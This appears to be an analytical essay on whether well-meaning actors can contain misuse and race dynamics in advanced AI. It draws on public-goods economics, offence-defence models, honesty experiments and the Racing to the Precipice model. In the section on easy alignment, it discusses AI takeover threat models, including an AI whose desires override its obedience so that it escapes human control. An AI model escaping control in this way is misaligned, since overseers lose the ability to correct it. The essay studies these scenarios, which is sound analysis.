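All three rules apply to intrusions into computer networks. An extortionist attacking a hospital needs only one unrepaired machine or one careless employee, so the hospital's network is only as safe as its weakest point. Across a country, the losses from separate break-ins add up as they do in fraud, unless thousands of organisations run the same flawed software. In that case, finding the flaw is a best-shot problem, because one skilled defender can write a repair for everybody, although each organisation still has to install it.

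Preventing an engineered pandemic is a weakest-link problem, because one laboratory or one person can start an outbreak, however careful the others are. In the response, developing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, while getting people to take it is closer to a sum of individual efforts. An attempted takeover by an AI has a similar structure. One developer is enough to build the system, but stopping it might depend on the defenders' combined resources, as under the strategy-stealing assumption, or on the single most capable defender.

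Optimists and critics disagree partly because they focus on different stages of an attack. LeCun's comparison with police and armies concerns what happens after somebody attacks, when many strong defenders help, while Bengio's phrase "someone on Earth" concerns whether anybody attacks at all. A good response is usually enough for fraud, because banks can refund customers and victims can recover. But in a fast pandemic, many people might die before even the best laboratory had a vaccine ready.

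Hirshleifer's main result, which seems at first to favour the optimists, is that people come closer to providing the amount of a public good that is best for the community under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule. A family that neglects its stretch of sea wall floods its own house too, and cannot rely on the neighbours to make up for it. Hirshleifer thinks this is why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in experiments where participants chose in sequence, and report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that the results strongly confirmed it.

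A laboratory would also have a strong reason to take care if it believed that its own mistake could kill everyone, including its staff. But some actors are careless partly because they don't believe this. A bad actor is a worse problem because it wants to cause harm, whereas all the families in Hirshleifer's model want to keep the island dry.

The best-shot rule instead makes the shortfall worse, because everyone can wait for someone else to do the work. This counts against the claim that good actors will supply the defences. A thousand well-meaning companies might all agree that the world needs better detection of new pathogens, but each leave it to the others.

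Few real cases fit either of Hirshleifer's two rules exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats them as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. Laboratory safety is probably a weaker-link good, because the worst laboratories matter most but the others still count. If 100 laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a disastrous leak every year, the annual chance of at least one leak is about 9.5 per cent. If 90 of them eliminate the danger, that chance falls to about 1 per cent, even though ten careless laboratories remain. The optimists are right that widespread adoption does a great deal of good when each actor's chance of causing a disaster is small and the number of actors is limited.

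### Mistakes by good actors

One actor can also undo the caution of many without being malicious or especially careless. Suppose ten laboratories have each developed the same powerful model and are deciding whether to publish its weights, and that publishing would be harmful. Each laboratory investigates honestly and has a 90 per cent chance of discovering this. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly concludes that publication is safe is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. One release is enough to cause the harm, since nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

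The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem they call the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would help. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Adding well-meaning people makes this worse, because it raises the chance that one of them will badly misjudge the benefits.

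Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*, by which people in this position give some weight to what the others think before acting alone. They might share their evidence, vote or defer to an institution. In the example, if the ten laboratories published only when at least six thought it safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65 per cent to less than 0.02 per cent. A majority with good judgement therefore gives much better protection when it can bind the minority than when anyone can go ahead alone.

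The example makes voting look better than it would be in practice. Laboratories that use the same tests will often make the same mistakes, so they could all be wrong at once. Competing companies may also have commercial reasons to think their own product is safe. Still, the curse is a problem for the claim that good intentions and working techniques are enough, because all ten laboratories have good intentions, and one can cause harm even if the other nine decide correctly.

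### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom extended this concern about single actors to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need materials that are hard to obtain. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home from ordinary materials. The parable about posting bomb-making instructions to every household describes much the same world.

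Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone strongly disapproves of, and they cannot reliably solve serious problems of cooperation among themselves. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question.

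A black ball needs three properties: it must be extremely destructive, easy to use and hard to defend against. Bengio's FAQ argues that AI is easy to use. He points out that few people can get nuclear material and the equipment to make a bomb, whereas anybody can download software or use an AI system over the internet, generally without a licence, and instruct it in plain language. He sees a similar development in synthetic biology, where individuals can now order microbes with new DNA that even a biologist would find hard to assess. But easy access to a weak tool is not very dangerous, so critics also have to show that AI will let small groups cause damage on the scale of a civilisation. If they can, intent alignment will not help much, because a person who wants to release a pathogen needs an obedient AI as much as the extortionist does.

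Bostrom's solutions include much better preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Either could stop the few people who want destruction, but would be dangerous if misused. A government that can watch everyone closely enough to prevent a home-made catastrophe can also watch its opponents. So the hypothesis is an argument for concentrating power, which many supporters of open AI consider the greater threat.

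### When more investment helps the defender

These arguments all depend on how hard it is to stop an attack. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance can change, and even reverse, when both sides do more of the same thing, although people often talk about it as a fixed property of a technology.

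Their clearest model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit because the software's developers and users do not know about them. A system contains N flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, with enough effort to find A and D of them respectively. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has enough effort to find more than N flaws, the expected number of zero days the attacker obtains is

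A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws, the model gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days for an attacker who makes an equal effort | Zero days for an attacker who makes a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. The last column applies their formula to an outnumbered attacker, who has a tenth as many zero days but follows the same pattern. Even when defenders do ten times as much work as attackers, growth on both sides helps the attackers until the defenders have found half the flaws.

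Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops at a thinly held point and break through. As both armies grow, the defender becomes able to hold the whole front in strength, while the attacker can usefully fit only so many troops into one place. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost seems to have been a significant reason the French did not extend the Maginot Line.

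From these cases they derive four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

1. Full coverage of any one point of attack stops nearly all attacks there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at any one.

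Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the missile it aims at, and every missile that gets through hits its target. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender 10 interceptors, one missile gets through on average. With 1,000 on each side, 100 get through. A defender with unlimited interceptors could in theory surround a ship with them, but they would get in each other's way and could hit friendly forces. More investment on both sides therefore seems to help only the attacker.

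The model of software flaws partly supports Zuckerberg's claim that widely available AI would help to repair every system. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that AI effectively increases the effort on both sides, because an automated tool can search far more code than a person can. If defenders' tools eventually find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, the defenders win decisively. The short-term effect is ambiguous. More searching may favour attackers, but if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders.

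The simple model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. But a hospital that has not installed last month's repair is still vulnerable to a known flaw, so real defenders need more than the model implies.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and most forms of terrorism, the cases that worry critics most, for future work. Their conditions still suggest that the balance between attack and defense in biology may depend less on how much defenders spend than on whether they choose general protections over specific ones. If defenders had to prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design, they could probably never cover every point of attack. Cleaner indoor air and good protective equipment would work against many airborne pathogens at once, including unknown ones, so full coverage would be a more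 realistic aim.

### If alignment turned out to be easy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in an essay that AI is easy to control, and put the risk of human extinction from it at 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes (2023) replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that even if the technical problem of controlling AI had an easy solution, a catastrophic takeover by out-of-control AI would still be likely.

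His argument begins with an AI that wants some result very badly, as a person might want to get out of debt. If that desire is stronger than the AI's habits of obedience, and the AI is capable enough, it would naturally escape human control. Someone might build such an AI even when safer designs exist. Some people who badly want more efficient solar cells, victory in a war, money or fame will conclude that the best way to get them is to build an AI that wants the same thing. Others will think it unethical to create only subservient AIs, or will trust a precaution that does not work. A few would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and some would build such an AI just to see what happens.

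Most of these people are not trying to hurt anyone. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says that some of the people he considers most likely to ignore good practice are leading AI researchers who dismiss the danger. Laws requiring companies to check their customers' identities would not stop these researchers, because they build the systems themselves. Byrnes also expects the number of people with the necessary skills, N in the first calculation, to keep growing as algorithms improve.

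Byrnes therefore expects the future to contain both AIs under close human supervision and out-of-control AIs that ruthlessly seek power. He says the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, regulation and many other factors. He leans towards pessimism, for reasons he set out in an October 2022 post on defending the world against such systems, but accepts that reasonable people can disagree. He is more confident that nobody who thinks carefully about the problem could put the risk as low as 1 per cent.

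Belrose answered in the comments that the 1 per cent figure excluded failures resembling misuse, so her first reply to Byrnes had not dealt with them. She argued that good humans have kept bad ones more or less under control for millennia, and that this is strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same to rogue ones. She found the evidence on the offence-defence balance mixed and weakly expected defence to have the advantage, mainly because power would become more centralised. LeCun and Zuckerberg, however, hope to avoid centralisation.

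Another commenter mentioned the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans, and asked whether good people had kept bad people under sufficient control. These examples are awkward for Belrose because many of those responsible were respected merchants, settlers and officials with the law on their side, rather than a weak minority on the fringes of society. The examples show that civilisation can survive while the strong do terrible things to the weak. They do not show that it is likely to collapse, which was the question Belrose was addressing.

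The historical record is also limited because, for most of those millennia, a single murderer could kill only a few people before others intervened. It therefore mostly shows how well societies cope with attackers who have little destructive power. The nuclear age is a closer comparison, but it is short. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would still be 45 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war would therefore be weak evidence against a yearly risk of that size, which would be unacceptable if it continued for centuries.

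Belrose's argument counts against the view that catastrophe is almost inevitable, since societies have adapted to many new dangers. She was replying to a commenter who thought the odds were roughly even. Her argument is strongest if AI spreads gradually and good actors get each new capability at about the same time as bad ones. It is weaker if AI gives individuals a kind of destructive power they have never had before.

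Seth Herd, who works on alignment, also agreed in a comment under Byrnes's post that easy alignment would not reduce the risk to anything near 1 per cent. He argued that if many people have access to powerful AI, someone will either make a mistake or use it destructively, "probably rather quickly". He developed the point in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, where he supposes that alignment succeeds and produces artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities or better) that faithfully serves whoever controls it. Herd expects the number of these systems, each able to improve itself, to grow unless someone prevents it. He concludes that people would still need to limit how widely the systems spread.

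Limiting their spread could mean taking control of the world forever, or only stopping any other AI from taking control of it for the foreseeable future. A reader of Herd's post drew this distinction and suggested that the second might be much easier. The second is also less frightening, since it could in principle leave most human affairs alone. But whoever enforced the limit would need to detect and stop new projects everywhere, and to remain trustworthy for as long as the limit lasted.

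### What each side has to assume

Optimists can rely on a well-meaning majority if they assume that AI will not give individuals the means to cause a catastrophe, that only a few people will have those means, or that defences will stop practically every attempt. Each assumption needs its own evidence. The assumptions are reasonable for fraud, and perhaps in the long run for software flaws. For engineered pathogens, optimists have to explain how defenders would cover every point of attack, or why very few people would try.

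Critics have to assume that at least a few malicious people will be competent, get hold of a sufficiently capable AI, remove or avoid its safeguards, and succeed before anyone stops them. If each of these four steps had an independent one-in-ten chance, only one in ten thousand would-be attackers would complete them all. But AI could make several of the steps easier at once, and the chances would then no longer be independent. An AI that supplies expert knowledge and helps its user avoid detection would improve the chances at both the first step and the last.

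Restricting access, as Herd and Bengio propose, assumes that the people who keep access are at least as trustworthy as those who lose it. The first calculation gave everyone the same one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophe. A government or company with one of only a handful of superhuman AIs may have far more to gain than an ordinary person from using it against others, and may face fewer people able to stop it. If a thousand such holders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of abusing their position in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would again be 63 per cent.

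## Behavioural studies and surveys on how many people mean well

Nobody knows what share of people would attempt a catastrophe if they had the means, but researchers have measured how people behave when they could gain from dishonesty or selfishness. They found that most people are more honest than economists expected, which supports only part of the optimists' case.

### Lost wallets

Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Lukas Zünd published a field experiment on everyday honesty in *Science* in 2019. Their assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would take a wallet to the counter of a business such as a hotel or bank, say somebody must have lost it, and leave it with an employee. The wallet contained an invented owner's contact details, and the researchers counted how many employees wrote to that owner. According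 to Silicon Canals, an online magazine, employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with a modest sum.

People were more likely to report a wallet with money than one without in 38 of the 40 countries, according to the University of Michigan, which also gives a rate of 72 per cent for wallets with a large sum. But the researchers tested the large sum, $94.15, in only three countries, and The Economist puts the gain over the smaller sum at about ten percentage points. Roughly half of the rise from 51 per cent for the smaller sum to 72 per cent for the large one therefore comes from comparing different sets of countries.

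The University of Zurich reports that many academic economists and members of the public had expected people to keep the fuller wallets. Maréchal's explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, which can matter more to them than the money. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistant's apparent choice not to keep the money may also have prompted the employee to be honest.

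Even in the most favourable test, 28 per cent of the employees never wrote to the wallet's owner. Some were probably busy or forgetful, and keeping a wallet is very different from wanting to kill anyone. A more serious limitation is that no experiment of this size can detect very rare intentions. If researchers watched 17,303 people and none of them did something terrible, the true rate could still be as high as one in 5,800, or about 170 per million, at 95 per cent confidence. When a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, even a rate of one in a million is dangerous, and ruling out anything higher would take about three million observations.

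### Cooperation that depends on others

Reporting a lost wallet takes a few minutes and helps one identifiable person, whereas testing an AI system for months is expensive and mostly benefits strangers and competitors. Economists study such choices with public-goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. A player could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each contributed token cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. Players also filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The researchers then applied the table of one randomly chosen player in each group, so the answers had real consequences.

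In a laboratory study by Fischbacher and his co-authors, half of the participants were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more, and about a third were *free riders*, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Other laboratory studies also found that roughly half of people are conditional cooperators. People asked to support a charity also give more, on average, when they know that many others have given.

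Suppose three conditional cooperators and one free rider play repeated rounds, and each cooperator gives the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. Each cooperator gives 20 tokens in the first round, 13.3 in the second, 8.9 in the third and only 2.6 by the sixth, although none of them has become less decent. Contributions would fall just as fast among 100 companies if 33 were free riders. With only one free rider among the 100, they would fall by about 1 per cent a round, so a very large majority of cooperators could keep cooperation going for a long time.

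A developer might spend three months testing a model if its rivals did the same, but refuse if it expected them to release theirs in the meantime. It means no harm and is willing to take reasonable precautions, so it is a good actor. But whether it adopts an expensive alignment technique depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and it may be wrong.

Punishment can stop cooperation from declining. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce the income of other players. Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further their contributions fell short, even though the punishers gained nothing material from it. This raised cooperation a great deal. The players could see what everyone in the group had given, but a company cannot easily see whether a rival has cut its testing short. Punishment would therefore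 need inspectors or some other way of finding out.

### Malevolent people and power

The premise that most actors mean well gives everyone equal weight, but some people have more power over AI than others. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with malevolent traits, such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, often rise to power. They point out that dictators with high levels of these traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and argue that advanced technology could allow such people to do harm on a still larger scale.

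Even a modest tendency for malevolent people to reach positions of power would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of adults have severely malevolent traits, which is about the share that clinicians usually give for psychopathy alone, and that these people are five times as likely as anyone else to end up running a government or a large company. They would then make up nearly 5 per cent of leaders. The chance of finding at least one among twenty randomly chosen leaders would be about 63 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if leaders were like everyone else.

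Nobody can calculate the real multiplier from the historical record. Infamous dictators show that malevolent people can reach the top, but not how many tried and failed, or what proportion of all leaders they are. Psychologists also have to judge dead dictators from a distance, and are tempted to infer their character from their crimes. And many people with these traits never seriously hurt anyone, partly because courts, elections and boards of directors restrain them. So Althaus and Baumann give a good reason to doubt that leaders are as harmless as the average employee at a hotel counter, but they don't measure the difference.

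### Motive without ability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass killing has been rare partly because the people who wanted to do it lacked the ability. Making a dangerous pathogen takes years of training, and people who complete it usually have a career and a settled life to lose. AI could give that ability to people without the training. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, Amodei writes that a "disturbed loner" without the necessary discipline or skill will be "elevated to the capability level of the PhD virologist".

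Many terrorists are fairly well educated, as Amodei acknowledges in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This seems to count against his argument, but it is what we would expect to see if he were right. Suppose that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic and only ten have the skill needed. Every successful attacker will then be highly skilled, although 99 per cent of those with the motive are not. If AI supplied the missing skill, the number of capable attackers would rise from ten to 1,000 without any change in motives.

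Amodei describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and their behaviour as unpredictable and irrational. He worries most about biology because attacks could be very destructive and are very hard to defend against.

He also recalls Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose members killed 14 people and injured many more by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had the motive, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. Before the subway attack, it had tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo was a nearly harmless strain used in vaccines.

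Amodei can reasonably take this as evidence that Aum failed for lack of expertise, and that an AI able to point out the mistake with the strain would have made the group far more dangerous. A sceptic can answer that a rich organisation with scientists and years to prepare still failed at the practical work, which is hard to learn from advice.

Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, makes a point like the sceptic's in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. If this were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

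Xing was discussing whether an AI could wipe out humanity, so his objection applies less to smaller attacks. In a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Amodei also imagines people being "walked through the process" of making and releasing a weapon, not just given a design. An assistant that could explain why an attempt failed would supply some of the instructions missing from Xing's Lego set. Laboratory trials can measure whether AI gives beginners that much help.

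However, a trial would not settle how great the danger is. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines the possibility that individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and warns that it is unclear what tests of an AI's capabilities mean for the risk to society. Estimating that risk also requires knowing how many people want to start an epidemic and how many would persist through months of failed experiments. Neither the wallet experiment nor the public-goods games can supply those numbers.

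### States with suspected weapons programmes

Some states have for decades had the ability that Amodei's loner lacks. The US State Department's arms control report (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had capabilities since at least the 1960s. According to The Washington Times (2025), China's military continued research on biology and toxins with potential military uses in 2024, and used AI in the work.

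These are one government's judgements about its rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. Even if every suspicion is correct, the four countries are only about 2 per cent of the treaty's members, but they include China and Russia, which have two of the world's most powerful militaries.

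None of the four is publicly known to have caused mass deaths with a biological weapon. In the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz say deterrence is much of the reason states suspected of holding anthrax have not used it to kill on a vast scale. If they are right, AI that only made a biological weapons programme more efficient might change little, but AI that let a state hide the origin of an attack, or protect its own population first, would weaken deterrence.

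### What AI researchers worry about

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers for its newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that around 70 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that dangerous groups might obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses. About as many were worried that authoritarian governments would use AI to control their populations. Only 46 per cent were as worried about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the danger alignment techniques address most directly.

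Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Respondents also reported how concerned they were, not how many dangerous groups they thought existed, and experts in machine learning have no special knowledge of that number.

Other surveys also show that misuse is a prominent worry, but not that it dominates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent). A Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, also found that most saw the main dangers in how people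 use AI, though the poll is too small to add much evidence.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry, according to Portfolio. Someone who thinks first of a more ordinary worry can still be seriously concerned about engineered viruses when a questionnaire mentions them.

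### Decent people in rival organisations

Even if researchers knew exactly how decent individuals are, they could not infer from this how companies and governments will behave. An employee who keeps a lost wallet has to see himself as a thief. But an executive who cuts a safety test short can believe she is keeping a less scrupulous competitor from winning, and an official who approves a weapons programme can believe he is protecting his country from a rival's. Rivalry lets people justify the risk to themselves, so the wish to think well of themselves no longer holds them back.

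The employee with the wallet also decides alone, whereas in a company or a ministry a few people decide for thousands, and those who disagree can often do little except leave. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought its work was too dangerous, but the company carried on without him.

People inside these institutions may also see the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a 2026 survey of people who work in national security. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. Officials who hold that view may still support faster development if they expect a hostile state to go ahead regardless.

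Laws and treaties could change what conditional cooperators expect others to do. An MIT Sloan article on the study of 272 experts quotes the argument that such "collective-action mechanisms may become necessary". They suit conditional cooperators well, because a government that is confident others are complying has less reason to break the rules itself. But governments need some basis for that confidence. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so each member has to rely on its own intelligence services to judge whether the others are complying.

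## Whether developers adopt safety measures: models of competition and the record

Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to align it. A bank won't pay for an assistant that invents account balances, and a hospital won't keep one that deletes patient records to save disk space.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave another reason for optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019). He expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before any could fail catastrophically. He also expected researchers to correct the underlying faults instead of patching the symptoms and releasing the systems again. As an example, he said that a great deal of research on fairness followed once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair.

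Shah estimated a chance of very roughly 90 per cent that AI would not wipe out humanity by pursuing its own goals, even if the people then worried about the long-term future did nothing more. The estimate leaves out misuse and depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he thought the chance of doom might be 70 per cent or more.

He doubted that competition would overcome developers' caution. In a nuclear stand-off, each side benefits from being able to hurt the other, but an AI that escaped control would kill its developers along with everyone else. He also didn't think that AI development had a finishing line. He expected whoever got ahead to gain some power without winning everything, which would leave less reason to take risks.

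The fairness example supports a narrower conclusion than Shah drew from it. He said that developers kept deploying AI while they worked on fairness, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that developers were willing to fund research into a fault, but not that they would withdraw a profitable product until they had fixed it. Shah added that evidence about how AI researchers deal with problems could change his mind, and there is much more of that evidence now than in 2019.

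### What safety costs and who benefits

The alignment tax is the main reason to doubt that developers will adopt every useful technique. Part of it is money for testers, security staff and computing power. For example, a monitor that checks a model's answers might add 10 per cent to the cost of every answer. Another part is lost usefulness, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones.

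Delay may be the biggest disadvantage of adopting safety measures. Suppose a developer has a two-month lead and thorough testing takes three months. If its rival skips the tests, the developer will release its model a month after the rival instead of two months before.

The benefits of safety go mostly to people outside the company that pays for it. Commenting on a public debate in which Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides, the machine-learning researcher Krueger called the industry's assurance that "we'll make it safe" bogus, because safety from extinction is a common good and basic economics predicts that companies will supply too little of it. If a precaution costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which 1 per cent would fall on the company, it prevents harm worth ten times its cost but saves the company only $10 million.

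Shah observes that extinction would be as bad for developers as for everyone else. Fear for their own lives should make executives careful, but probably less careful than the rest of the world would want. If a company with 5,000 employees values all their lives, it is still considering less than a millionth of the people at risk.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose. Every team in the model wants the project to succeed, and a team that takes full precautions runs no risk of disaster. The optimists' assumptions of good intentions and working techniques therefore both hold in the model, and disaster can happen only because teams choose not to use the techniques fully.

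Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety is s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

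Take two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability, and let μ and e both be 1. Both have chosen safety s, and one of them considers lowering it by a percentage point:

1. The team's chance of winning rises by one percentage point, from 50 to 51 per cent.
2. Each extra win is worth s to the team, because that is the chance that its project will succeed. It gains 0.01 × s.
3. Half the time, however, the team would have won anyway, and its project is now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster. It loses 0.01 × 0.5.
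4. If s is above 0.5, the gain is larger than the loss and the team lowers its safety. If s is below 0.5, the team does better by raising it. Both teams settle at 0.5.

The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, although either team could have made its own project perfectly safe. If both teams took full precautions, each could expect a value of 0.5, because it would win half the time and its project would succeed whenever it won. At the level of precaution they actually choose, each can expect only 0.25.

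The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. A team with four rivals would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so it loses less by making its own project more dangerous. Reducing enmity lowers the risk because losing to a rival is then less bad.

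More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, and its project has a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

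When μ is higher, skill matters more and teams gain less by skipping precautions, which lowers the risk in all three cases. If μ is high enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even lower the risk, because the winner will probably be so capable that it doesn't need to skip precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers build trust, share discoveries or merge.

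Developers publish benchmark results for most new AI systems, so real competition is probably closest to the last column. If so, the model is a reason not to want several laboratories to reach self-improving AI at about the same time, as Zuckerberg hopes they will. The leader would then have almost no advantage and would take almost no precautions, unless the laboratories had already found a way to coordinate.

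The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured μ or e for real companies. The model also assumes a single race with a definite end, which Shah doubted, and it leaves out customers, courts and warnings from earlier accidents. But it does show that a race can lead even careful people to behave carelessly. In the worked case, each team weighs the danger correctly, yet together they still produce a 50% chance of disaster.

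Enmity may be highest between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could turn into a race to the bottom on safety. They note that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. But they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American efforts to get ahead could start a race.

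Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in aligning AI would make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have made people complacent about nuclear deterrence. That danger would exist even if alignment techniques worked.

### Which methods have spread

Developers have been quick to adopt alignment methods that also improve the product. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Christiano helped develop the method as alignment research. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The method therefore has a negative alignment tax, and developers in the United States, Europe and China have adopted versions of it.

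Precautions that customers do not notice have spread less widely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. All but five had a documented compliance standard, such as the information security certificates that business customers often ask for. But ten had no documented safety framework, and only half referred to one of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, one had a documented safety framework and one had a documented compliance standard, although the companies may not publish what they do.

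The difference between five and ten is small, but it is in the direction Krueger's argument predicts. Suppliers pay for certificates because a customer whose data leaks will blame them, but few customers choose an assistant based on how well its developer has prepared for an engineered pandemic.

### Safety policies and signatures

*Frontier safety policies*, also called frameworks, are the main public evidence about the more expensive precautions. In them, a developer describes how it will test its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously. They differ in how often the developer tests, where it sets the thresholds, and whether the strictest response is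 to pause development or to delete the model.

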